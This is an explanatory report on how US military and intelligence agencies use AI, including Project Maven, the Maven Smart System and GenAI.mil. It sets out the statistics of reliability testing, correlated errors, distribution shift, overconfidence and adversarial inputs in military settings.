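# Military and intelligence uses of AI in the United States, and the reliability they require

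## What the American military and intelligence agencies use AI for

The armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in aerial and satellite imagery, propose targets, steer drones, summarise reports and do office work. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, applies the term to any machine that does what would normally take human intelligence, such as recognising a pattern or making a prediction. This includes much older software whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Newer systems learned their tasks from examples, and nobody, including their builders, can fully explain why they produce a particular output. Anyone who relies on them in an operation therefore needs another basis for doing so, such as testing, limits on what the system may do, a person who checks the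 results, or research into how the system works internally.

### Software that learns from examples

Rules for finding trucks in drone video are hard to write by hand. From above, trucks and sheds both look like rectangles, a truck's shadow changes with the time of day and the weather, and a tree may hide part of the truck. With a neural network, nobody has to write these rules. The network takes in the image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, most commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as 0.93 for truck and 0.04 for shed.

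At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training improves them. People label a large set of images, a program runs each image through the network, and a single number, the loss *L*, measures how far the scores fall from the label. Calculus gives the effect of each weight *w* on the loss, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

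Here η is a small step size. After many rounds the network scores most of the training images correctly and, if the training went well, new images that resemble them.

A reviewer can read a program made of rules. Air-defence software, for example, might classify as a missile any object that flies above a certain speed, descends at a certain angle and sends no friendly identification signal. That may be a terrible rule, but the reviewer can work out which airliners it would misclassify, and change it. An engineer can also print out the truck-finder's weights, which are millions of decimals. No line of the printout defines a truck or shows whether the scores depend on the truck's outline or on the dirt roads where the trucks in the training images happened to be standing. Either would have produced the same results in training.

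A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers hide the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage and adjust the network's weights to raise the score of the one that came next. To write, the model produces one piece, adds it to the text so far and runs again. After this initial training, companies train the model further on examples and ratings until it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. The basic procedure doesn't check whether sentences are true, so a model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one.

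An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of permitted commands, such as searching a database, opening a file or sending a message. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each of twenty steps has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, and no mistakes are corrected, the whole job comes out right only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

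### What the machines do

The broadest official count is in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which somebody uses AI, so the count doesn't show how widely each one is used. A platform with a hundred thousand users and a tool for a single depot could each be one entry. It is more useful to sort the uses by what the AI does and what happens when it is wrong.

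The present wave of military and intelligence AI began with detecting objects in imagery. The department's best-known AI project is Maven. According to GAO, it finds and labels objects in pictures and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. A missed detection can leave a missile launcher unwatched, while a false alarm can waste an analyst's time or, if nobody notices the error, put a farmer's truck among the possible targets.

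The American military also uses AI to recommend targets. Its forces use the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, to combine intelligence feeds and help them find, rank and assign targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning that a person decides whether to act on the software's recommendations. An error that person misses can kill civilians or friendly troops.

The military uses AI to steer vehicles such as the RQ-28A, a small quadcopter that the Army began buying from Skydio in 2022 so that platoons could scout ahead. A soldier chooses where the drone goes, and neural networks use its camera images to estimate where walls and branches are so that it can fly around them. If an estimate is bad, the platoon loses a drone and its view over the next hill, whereas the same mistake in a jet fighter could destroy the aircraft and kill its pilot and people on the ground.

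Most personnel encounter AI as a tool for summarising and drafting. GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, and the intelligence agencies use similar models for their own reporting. Such tools appeal to an organisation that produces so many forms, briefing papers and talking points. Officials have used the portal for reports that Congress requires, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). An invented figure in one of these reports would mislead the lawmakers who decide the department's funding. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes a trial, announced in October, of using AI to help classify military information. An error there could expose a secret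 by marking it too low, or keep information from people who need it by marking it too high.

Personnel also build agents on GenAI.mil. A senior official put the number at 100,000 in the spring of 2026, while a departmental press release of 1 May put it in the hundreds of thousands. The two figures may count different things, and neither measures how many agents do useful work. The harm an agent's error can do depends almost entirely on its permissions. An agent that tidies slides can do little harm, but one with authority to order spare parts could spend all the money in a budget line before anyone checked. Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI office, said in September that it was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they do.

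### Project Maven since 2017

Nextgov's *NGA will take over Pentagon’s flagship AI program* (2022) says Project Maven's original purpose was to help analysts make better use of the footage that drones were collecting over the Middle East. According to Stanley, people were staring at screens for up to sixteen hours a day, and "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to apply image-recognition networks to the footage. It was called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, but soon became better known as Project Maven.

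The early work was mostly labelling images. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 by hand, and the collection later passed four million, covering warships and other military objects. Google supplied some of the technology at first, but after its employees protested, it announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract, and Palantir took over.

Project Maven split around 2022, and accounts of it often confuse the parts. Much of the image analysis went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial pictures for the military and the intelligence agencies. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reports that NGA Maven became a program of record on 7 November 2023. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which commanders see the results, was handled separately. In May 2024 the Defense Department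 signed a five-year contract for it worth up to $480 million, at first for five of the military's regional and functional commands. A year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System also become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, remarked in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that this status is about as permanent as anything in the department gets. (CJADC2 is the department's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.) As late as November, press reports still mentioned the directive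 but did not describe the change as complete.

Feinberg promised in his memo that Maven's new status as a program of record would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. By then American forces were already using the platform in real conflicts. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the services tend not to organise training and maintenance until something becomes a program of record, which was why Maven had lacked formal training. She also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it. Both points are plausible, and together they mean that the platform spread through the force before the arrangements that normally accompany a military system were in place.

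It has since become harder for outsiders to tell who is accountable. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Maven Smart System, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect a technical advance, but the office removed all but two of its officials from its redesigned website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

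### From sensor feed to proposed target

Stanley demonstrated the Maven Smart System in public in March 2026. His walk-through, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports at length, and earlier descriptions of the platform give roughly this sequence:

1. The platform takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, locations drawn from intercepted communications, and records of troops and supplies. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024. Since each source has its own format, software first translates everything into a common scheme, in which a tank is the same kind of entry whichever sensor picked it up.
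2. Neural networks search the imagery and attach categories to what they find. On the operator's screen, yellow outlines mark possible targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces or places that forces must not strike.
3. An operator selects an object with a few clicks ("left click, right click, left click", in Stanley's words). That turns it into a formal detection and moves it into a workflow, a queue in which staff can approve it, reject it or change its priority.
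4. For a target that stays in the queue, the software generates possible courses of action. It proposes an aircraft or other weapon, drawing on data about what is available, how long it would take to arrive and what it is carrying.
5. A person picks one of the options, and the platform passes the decision on to the forces that will carry it out. In an exercise in early 2023 Maven sent target data through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live bombs on a training target.

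All this used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people had to move information from one to the next. Combining the work on one screen has cut the time between spotting a target and being ready to fire on it from hours to minutes or less.

Much of that speed comes from ordinary software. The map, the queue and the message to the bomber don't need a neural network, and engineers can check them with standard methods. Neural networks produce the detections, and since 2025 the platform has also included language models. If a detection is wrong, a well-built queue will still send it to the bomber just as quickly. Errors can also come from outdated records, such as a record of what a building is used for.

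How much depends on the person varies with what commanders use the platform for. A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously, distinguished a system that proposes targets for people to review from one that forces use to do the targeting itself, and thought that Maven's new status could in theory move it from the first to the second. The official also complained that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. "It isn't", the official said, but granted that the video made that an easy conclusion to reach.

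### How far adoption has gone

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026. About 50,000 people had used it in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the figure passed 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran had raised demand. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Staff now use the platform for logistics, tracking unit readiness and budgeting as well as targeting.

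Use of the GenAI.mil portal has grown even faster. When the second Trump administration began in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI (models that produce text or images), many of them through models that military laboratories had built themselves. The portal had 1.3 million users by May 2026. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel and said about half a million of them seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The portal started with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August.

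Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes a higher number from the same week to another senior official. A portal cannot have more distinct users in one week than in its whole history, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials counted users differently. The half-million figure is probably more useful than Mazol's total, which includes anyone who tried the portal once in December and never came back.

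GenAI.mil handles unclassified material, including sensitive information that the government controls. For classified networks, the department has been adding suppliers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Of the companies that first supplied such models to the department, only Anthropic had models in use for classified work, through a partnership with Palantir. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover the department's two highest security levels for cloud computing, the higher of which allows top-secret material.

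The Defense Department no longer plans to depend on a single AI supplier for its most secret work, and has signed agreements with eight companies. Anthropic is not among them, after a dispute over limits on the use of its models, and by September the department was preparing to move all its classified work off those models. Companies also need clearance to operate, and in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had received it. Some of the eight mainly sell the chips or cloud computing that the models need to run. OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already in use for some military purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, saw a further benefit in having several suppliers, because users can put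 the same question to different models and learn from the differences that these systems do not all work alike.

Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread through the secret and top-secret networks and into the even more restricted special access programmes. He and Stanley spoke at length about computing power as an obstacle. The department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to fund secure ones of its own. Stanley said that "AI is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because of capacity. He wanted models that were "fit for purpose", meaning the right size and scope for the job, so that they would cost less to run.

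The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires them to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design.

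## Reliability and how much testing it takes to show it

The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability of a system to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Before testers can make much use of this definition, someone has to specify what the system is required to do, what counts as a failure, and what the conditions are.

Testers need a requirement with a pass mark, such as "marks at least 95 of every 100 launchers that a trained analyst can see in the image", rather than just "finds missile launchers". Such a requirement is much harder to write for language models, because people use them for almost anything. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) warn in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* that very broad use of a single model creates an "extremely large test universe".

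Failure is easy to define for a fuse that should explode. A launcher detector can fail in two ways, by missing a launcher or by flagging something else, and the consequences differ. For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, even if the final answer is right. It counts it as a success when a system that lacks the evidence for an answer refers the case to a person. That rule needs a limit, since an agent that referred every case to a person would never fail. Failures can also arise between components. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, so the repair is wrong even though every component seems to have worked.

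The conditions include the sensor, the altitude, the season and the terrain. Passing tests on summer images of desert shows that a detector is reliable on such images. How well it works under other conditions is a matter of robustness. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E), adds "a stated period of time", which the memorandum leaves out. The period doesn't matter for a program that classifies one image, but it does for a drone that must fly for two hours or an agent that works from its own notes for weeks.

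### How reliability differs from accuracy and safety

Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of a set of 100 tasks on average. Agent A completes the same 90 every time and fails the same ten. Agent B has a 90 per cent chance of completing each task. An office can avoid giving A the ten tasks it fails, but it can't do the same for B, which may fail on any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running every task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². They average this over all tasks to get the agent's score. A scores 1, and B scores about 0.64 given enough runs. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

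The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service and on general assistant tasks such as finding information online. The overall reliability score combined consistency, how well the agents coped with faults and reworded instructions, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. Over 24 months this score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose a good deal. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, and stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They are better evidence that accuracy can rise faster than reliability.

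Safety differs from reliability because it is about harm. A drone that fails to take off is unreliable but hurts nobody. Air-defence software might follow its specification exactly and still lead a crew to shoot down an airliner, because the specification contains a bad rule. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a high score.

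### How many trials it takes

If a system works with probability *R* in each trial, independently of the other trials, it will pass *n* trials without a failure with probability *Rⁿ*. A system that fails 1% of the time will pass ten trials in a row about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so ten straight successes are very weak evidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

The test has to be long enough that a system which falls short would probably fail it. Testers choose a confidence level *C*, such as 90 per cent, and make the test so long that a system with reliability *R* would pass with probability of only 1 − *C*:

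*Rⁿ* = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(*R*) = ln(1 − *C*), and therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 99 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, this is −2.3026 / −0.01005, or 229.1, which testers round up to 230.

| Reliability to be shown | Failure-free trials needed at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 |

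Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, requires about ten times as many trials. The confidence level matters much less. Raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases the number of failure-free trials needed to show 99 per cent reliability from 230 to 299.

A reliability figure means little without its confidence level. JPL, the NASA laboratory, points out in a technical report that five tests without a failure fit many combinations of reliability and confidence. By the formula, they show 87 per cent reliability at 50 per cent confidence, or 63 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, so a contractor could quote whichever sounded better. Confidence of 90 per cent means that a system no better than the reliability threshold would have had at most a 10 per cent chance of passing, not that there is a 90 per cent chance that the system is good enough.

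A long test can also fail a good system. A system with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent, which fails a tenth as often as a 99 per cent requirement allows, would still fail the 230-trial test about one time in five. If testers allow one failure, they need 388 trials. DOT&E recommends drawing a curve that gives the chance of passing for every level of true reliability, so that officials can see the risks of failing a good system and passing a bad one before they pay for the test.

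### Copies of a model fail together

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which the system will work. Two hundred and thirty frames from one video of one launcher are closer to a single trial than to 230 independent ones. Testing 230 copies of the detector on one image is no better, because copies of a neural network have identical weights and, apart from any deliberate randomness, give identical answers. It makes sense to test many fuses, because one may have a defect that another lacks, but testers of a neural network have to vary the images.

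Clustered failures also weaken evidence from the field. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of these reports and, once they allowed for clustering, could not distinguish the trend in Waymo's rate per mile from no change. The rate had seemed to be falling by about 2 per cent a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would have.

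Backups are least useful when they share the main system's failures. If three systems each fail 1 per cent of the time, they will all fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if they are identical copies that always fail on the same inputs.

Language models usually have some randomness, so copies of the same model can behave differently, but they can still fail together far more often than independent systems would. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which at least one did. Two independent agents that each failed one time in ten would both have failed on only about 5 per cent of such missions. Using a different model for the second agent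 reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further measurable difference.

Lauren Kahn suggests that military users put the same question to models from several suppliers. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched.

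A vote can't produce a right answer that no model has given. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions wrong, or 5.2 per cent. With so few cases the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent, but it would have been practically zero if the models had failed independently. The procedure for combining the answers can also fail, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that adding agents can't bring a system's failure rate below that of this procedure.

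### When the target is rare

A hypothetical area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one in six alarms is correct.

The detector classifies about 95 per cent of all the objects correctly, but anybody who heard only that figure would probably trust an alarm far too much. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 99 per cent of them correctly. Most of the detector's alarms are false because there are 99 other objects for every launcher. If half the objects were launchers, the same detector would give 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If commanders moved it from a crowded missile base to open countryside, a much larger share of its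 alarms would be false, even if both of its error rates stayed the same.

The detector's developers would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten of its alarms in the original area to be correct. By the formula, showing that rate at 90 per cent confidence would require testing the detector on 2,302 independent images without launchers and getting no false alarms. The developers would also need images of real launchers, which are harder to get, to show that the detector still found them.

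Whether one correct alarm in six is good enough depends on what people do with the alarms. The detector greatly helps an analyst decide what to look at first, because it narrows 10,000 objects to 590. If forces struck whatever it flagged, five strikes in six would hit something other than a launcher. A person who reviews only the alarms will also miss the five launchers that the detector missed.

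### Volume, chains and checking

If a system gets 1 per cent of targets wrong, it will make, on average, 10 errors in 1,000 targets and 50 in 5,000. If commanders would accept only ten errors in total, the error rate for 5,000 targets would have to fall to 0.2 per cent, and testing for that rate would take 1,151 failure-free trials instead of 230. If every unit uses the same model, errors may come in bunches, with none for weeks and then dozens in a town whose water tanks look like launchers from above.

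Errors compound over a chain of steps, as in the twenty-step job of an AI agent, so each step has to be more reliable than the whole chain. If five independent steps each work 99 per cent of the time, the chain works only about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). For the chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time. Shared failures matter less here than with backups, because five steps that each fail 1 per cent of the time can't make the chain fail more than 5 per cent of the time. Testing the chain from end to end is often simpler, and it may also expose mistakes between the steps, like the outdated repair procedure. If 230 complete runs all succeed, they directly support a claim that the chain is 99 per cent reliable.

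A simple formula brings these effects together. Let *N* be the number of uses, *p* the chance of an error in each, *d* the share of errors that somebody catches in time, and *h* the harm done by each error that gets through. Then

expected harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*

If total harm is capped, the permitted error rate *p* falls as the number of uses or the stakes rise, or as fewer people check the results. Rare targets separately tighten the requirement, as in the launcher example, because even a small false-alarm rate then produces more false alarms than correct detections. Good checking can offset a larger number of uses. At 5,000 targets and a 1 per cent error rate, reviewers who caught 80 per cent of the errors would reduce the expected number from 50 to 10. That assumes they catch the system's mistakes as easily as any others, but a tired analyst may well misread the same shapes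 that the detector misidentifies.

Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that AI agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomously they act. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

Wider use of a system doesn't always require it to be more reliable. If a hundred times as many people use a chatbot to draft talking points, there will be about a hundred times as many mistakes, but also as many more useful drafts. As long as each user reads the draft and a mistake takes a few minutes to fix, an error rate that was tolerable for one office is tolerable for all of them. A system that proposes air strikes would have to become more reliable if its use grew that much, because people limit the total number of wrongful deaths they will accept, and that limit doesn't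 rise with the number of strikes.

### What the military asks of ordinary weapons

The Defense Department has set reliability requirements for decades. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), written for the department, lists four criteria for these requirements: the mission needs them, engineers can achieve them, testers can test them, and their cost over the system's life is reasonable. For equipment that runs continuously, officials often state the requirement as an average time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a vehicle that must complete a ten-hour mission nine times in ten needs to average about 95 hours between failures (e^(−10/95) ≈ 0.90).

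The department has traditionally treated reliability as part of "suitability", which is roughly whether a system is in working order when troops need it. "Effectiveness" is whether the system can accomplish the mission when everything is working. A detector that misses a launcher while its hardware and software are running normally has an effectiveness problem, though it could still have an excellent record for time between failures. The memorandum's "perform as required" covers both. Effectiveness problems can also be harder to notice than a truck breaking down, because a false detection looks like any other detection on the screen.

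Ordinary weapons often miss their reliability requirements. The National Research Council reports that half of 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011 fell short of their reliability thresholds and that the Defense Department cancelled none of them. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found that 56 per cent of systems tested from 1997 to 2013 met theirs, with no improvement over time. IDA attributes the failures partly to unrealistic requirements and too little testing during development. So if AI only had to match what the department accepts in practice, it would face a fairly low standard.

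Realistic operational tests of conventional systems are also often too short to give a precise estimate of reliability, usually for lack of money, according to the National Research Council. Earlier developmental tests tend to make systems look more reliable than they are in the field, because highly trained users follow a script, often without an enemy trying to interfere. A missile's design may stay the same for years, but suppliers update AI models far more often. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about the old version may no longer hold for the new one, so testers must repeat any tests the change affects.

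Cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, are perhaps the closest comparison with AI used at high volume. Bomblets that don't explode can kill civilians for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) says that a 2008 policy required American forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 the Defense Department dropped that deadline and let commanders use older types in extreme situations.

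American and British forces used an estimated 1.8 to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, so munitions that just met the 1 per cent limit would have left 18,000 to 20,000 duds. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) examines how to test for a similar limit in American export law. That limit applies across all the environments in which forces are meant to use the weapon. The 230-trial rule gives a minimum for each environment, though bomblets from one canister land on the same ground in the same weather and are not really independent trials.

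Some manufacturers claim bomblet failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while people who clear the bomblets have often reported 10 to 30 per cent. The Congressional Research Service lists mud, vegetation, air temperature and the age of the bomblets among the factors that affect the rate. A test on dry, open ground with new bomblets would leave out most of these factors.

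## Robustness against unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

The White House memorandum defines a robust system as one that can maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those it was not designed for. No system can do this in every circumstance, so testers need a list of circumstances and a minimum level of performance for each. For example, they might require a launcher detector to find 95 of 100 launchers in clear desert and 80 in snow.

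Conditions can differ from the training data by chance or because someone wants the system to fail. Snow falls whether or not it confuses a detector, but an enemy who discovers that a painted tarpaulin confuses it will use more of them. A varied set of test images will probably include snow but probably not painted tarpaulins.

### Training in one place and working in another

Suppose a simple tank detector measures only how much darker an object is than the ground around it. In its training images, all from a desert, rocks are on average 10 units darker than the sand, and tanks are 30 units darker, each with a standard deviation of 5. Training sets the threshold halfway between these averages, so the detector labels anything more than 20 units darker as a tank. If the values follow a bell curve, it labels about 98 per cent of both tanks and rocks correctly.

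Then the army moves the detector somewhere snowy. Snow lies on the tanks, so they are now only 15 units darker than the ground, while bare rocks are 30 units darker. With the same dividing line, the detector finds 16 per cent of the tanks and labels 98 per cent of the rocks as tanks.

Researchers call this distribution shift. A distribution here means how often each kind of image turns up, together with its correct label. The average loss in use is

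average loss = Σ *P*use(image, label) × *L*(image, label)

where *P*use is the distribution that the detector meets in the field and *L* is its loss on each image. Training reduces the same sum with the training distribution in place of *P*use. If the two distributions differ, a low loss in training may mean little in the field. Holding back some of the desert images for a final test doesn't help, because they come from the training distribution too.

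Real networks also use shape and texture, so they rarely fail this completely, but an average score can still hide a bad failure in one condition. A detector that is right on 95 per cent of desert images and 30 per cent of snow images scores 88.5 per cent on a test set that is 90 per cent desert and 10 per cent snow, so testers need to report results for each condition separately.

### Maven outside the desert

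Project Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

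The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from a Bloomberg investigation of February 2024. An excerpt in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Maven did less well in broader tests. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises Bloomberg's findings that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. The percentages are given without the number of images or the false-alarm rate, so they provide only a rough idea of the gap.

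Snow became a practical problem in February 2022, when American forces began using Maven to help Ukraine. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. They also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed their suppliers to retrain the models overnight. A single model could need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The team kept about two dozen of its more than 1,500 models for Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, including 267 on one day.

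Retraining can evidently fix this kind of failure if there are people who notice it and images to retrain on. Both can be scarce at the start of a war. When the team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it learned that the Navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

These figures are all out of date, since the department has retrained or replaced the models many times. It doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison with analysts. According to the review of Manson's book, Maven still produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it reached Ukraine. In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones she had investigated. Developers had fed images of Chinese ships to a version of Maven's models, which could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer in tests. Part of the difficulty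 was fitting the software to many different drones.

Other military AI has performed better in unfamiliar conditions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, ran a programme called RACER to make vehicles drive themselves off-road. The programme held its final experiment at the Army's desert training centre in California. DARPA reports that the new system can work in places too complex and unpredictable for earlier ones. A vehicle has an easier task in one respect, because it can slow down when the ground ahead is unclear.

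### Confidently wrong

A wrong detection does less damage if the system marks it as doubtful. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program failed to do this. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. With a different sensor and viewing angle, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but it reported 90 per cent confidence.

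Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm (quoted in Fudzilla, 2021). The military may have many overhead pictures of something and hardly any from other angles. His figures are round numbers from a public talk, and later accounts have made the test sound more like combat than it was. Military Times, for instance, repeated the figures in 2026 as accuracy in "real conditions".

High confidence on unfamiliar data is not surprising, given how many classifiers calculate it. The network produces a raw score *z* for each category, and a formula turns the scores into confidences that add up to one:

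confidence in category *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

If a network gives an image raw scores of 4 for "missile" and 1 for "no missile", its confidence in "missile" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. This formula does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. An image of something absent from that data also gets 0.95 if it produces the same raw scores, and a rule that hides detections below 90 per cent would still show it. Engineers can add a separate monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs while the system runs.

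### When somebody causes the errors

An enemy can make an AI system fail by altering its inputs. DARPA (2019) describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a person could still read it but a self-driving car's software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Small changes can have such large effects because a network adds up many numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one pixel by a single step of brightness moves the total by only 0.01. If someone changes every pixel by one step, each in the direction that raises the total, it rises by 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a system can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on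 a deliberate change that is no larger. For the same reason, passing random tests doesn't prove that a system will withstand an enemy who chooses inputs deliberately.

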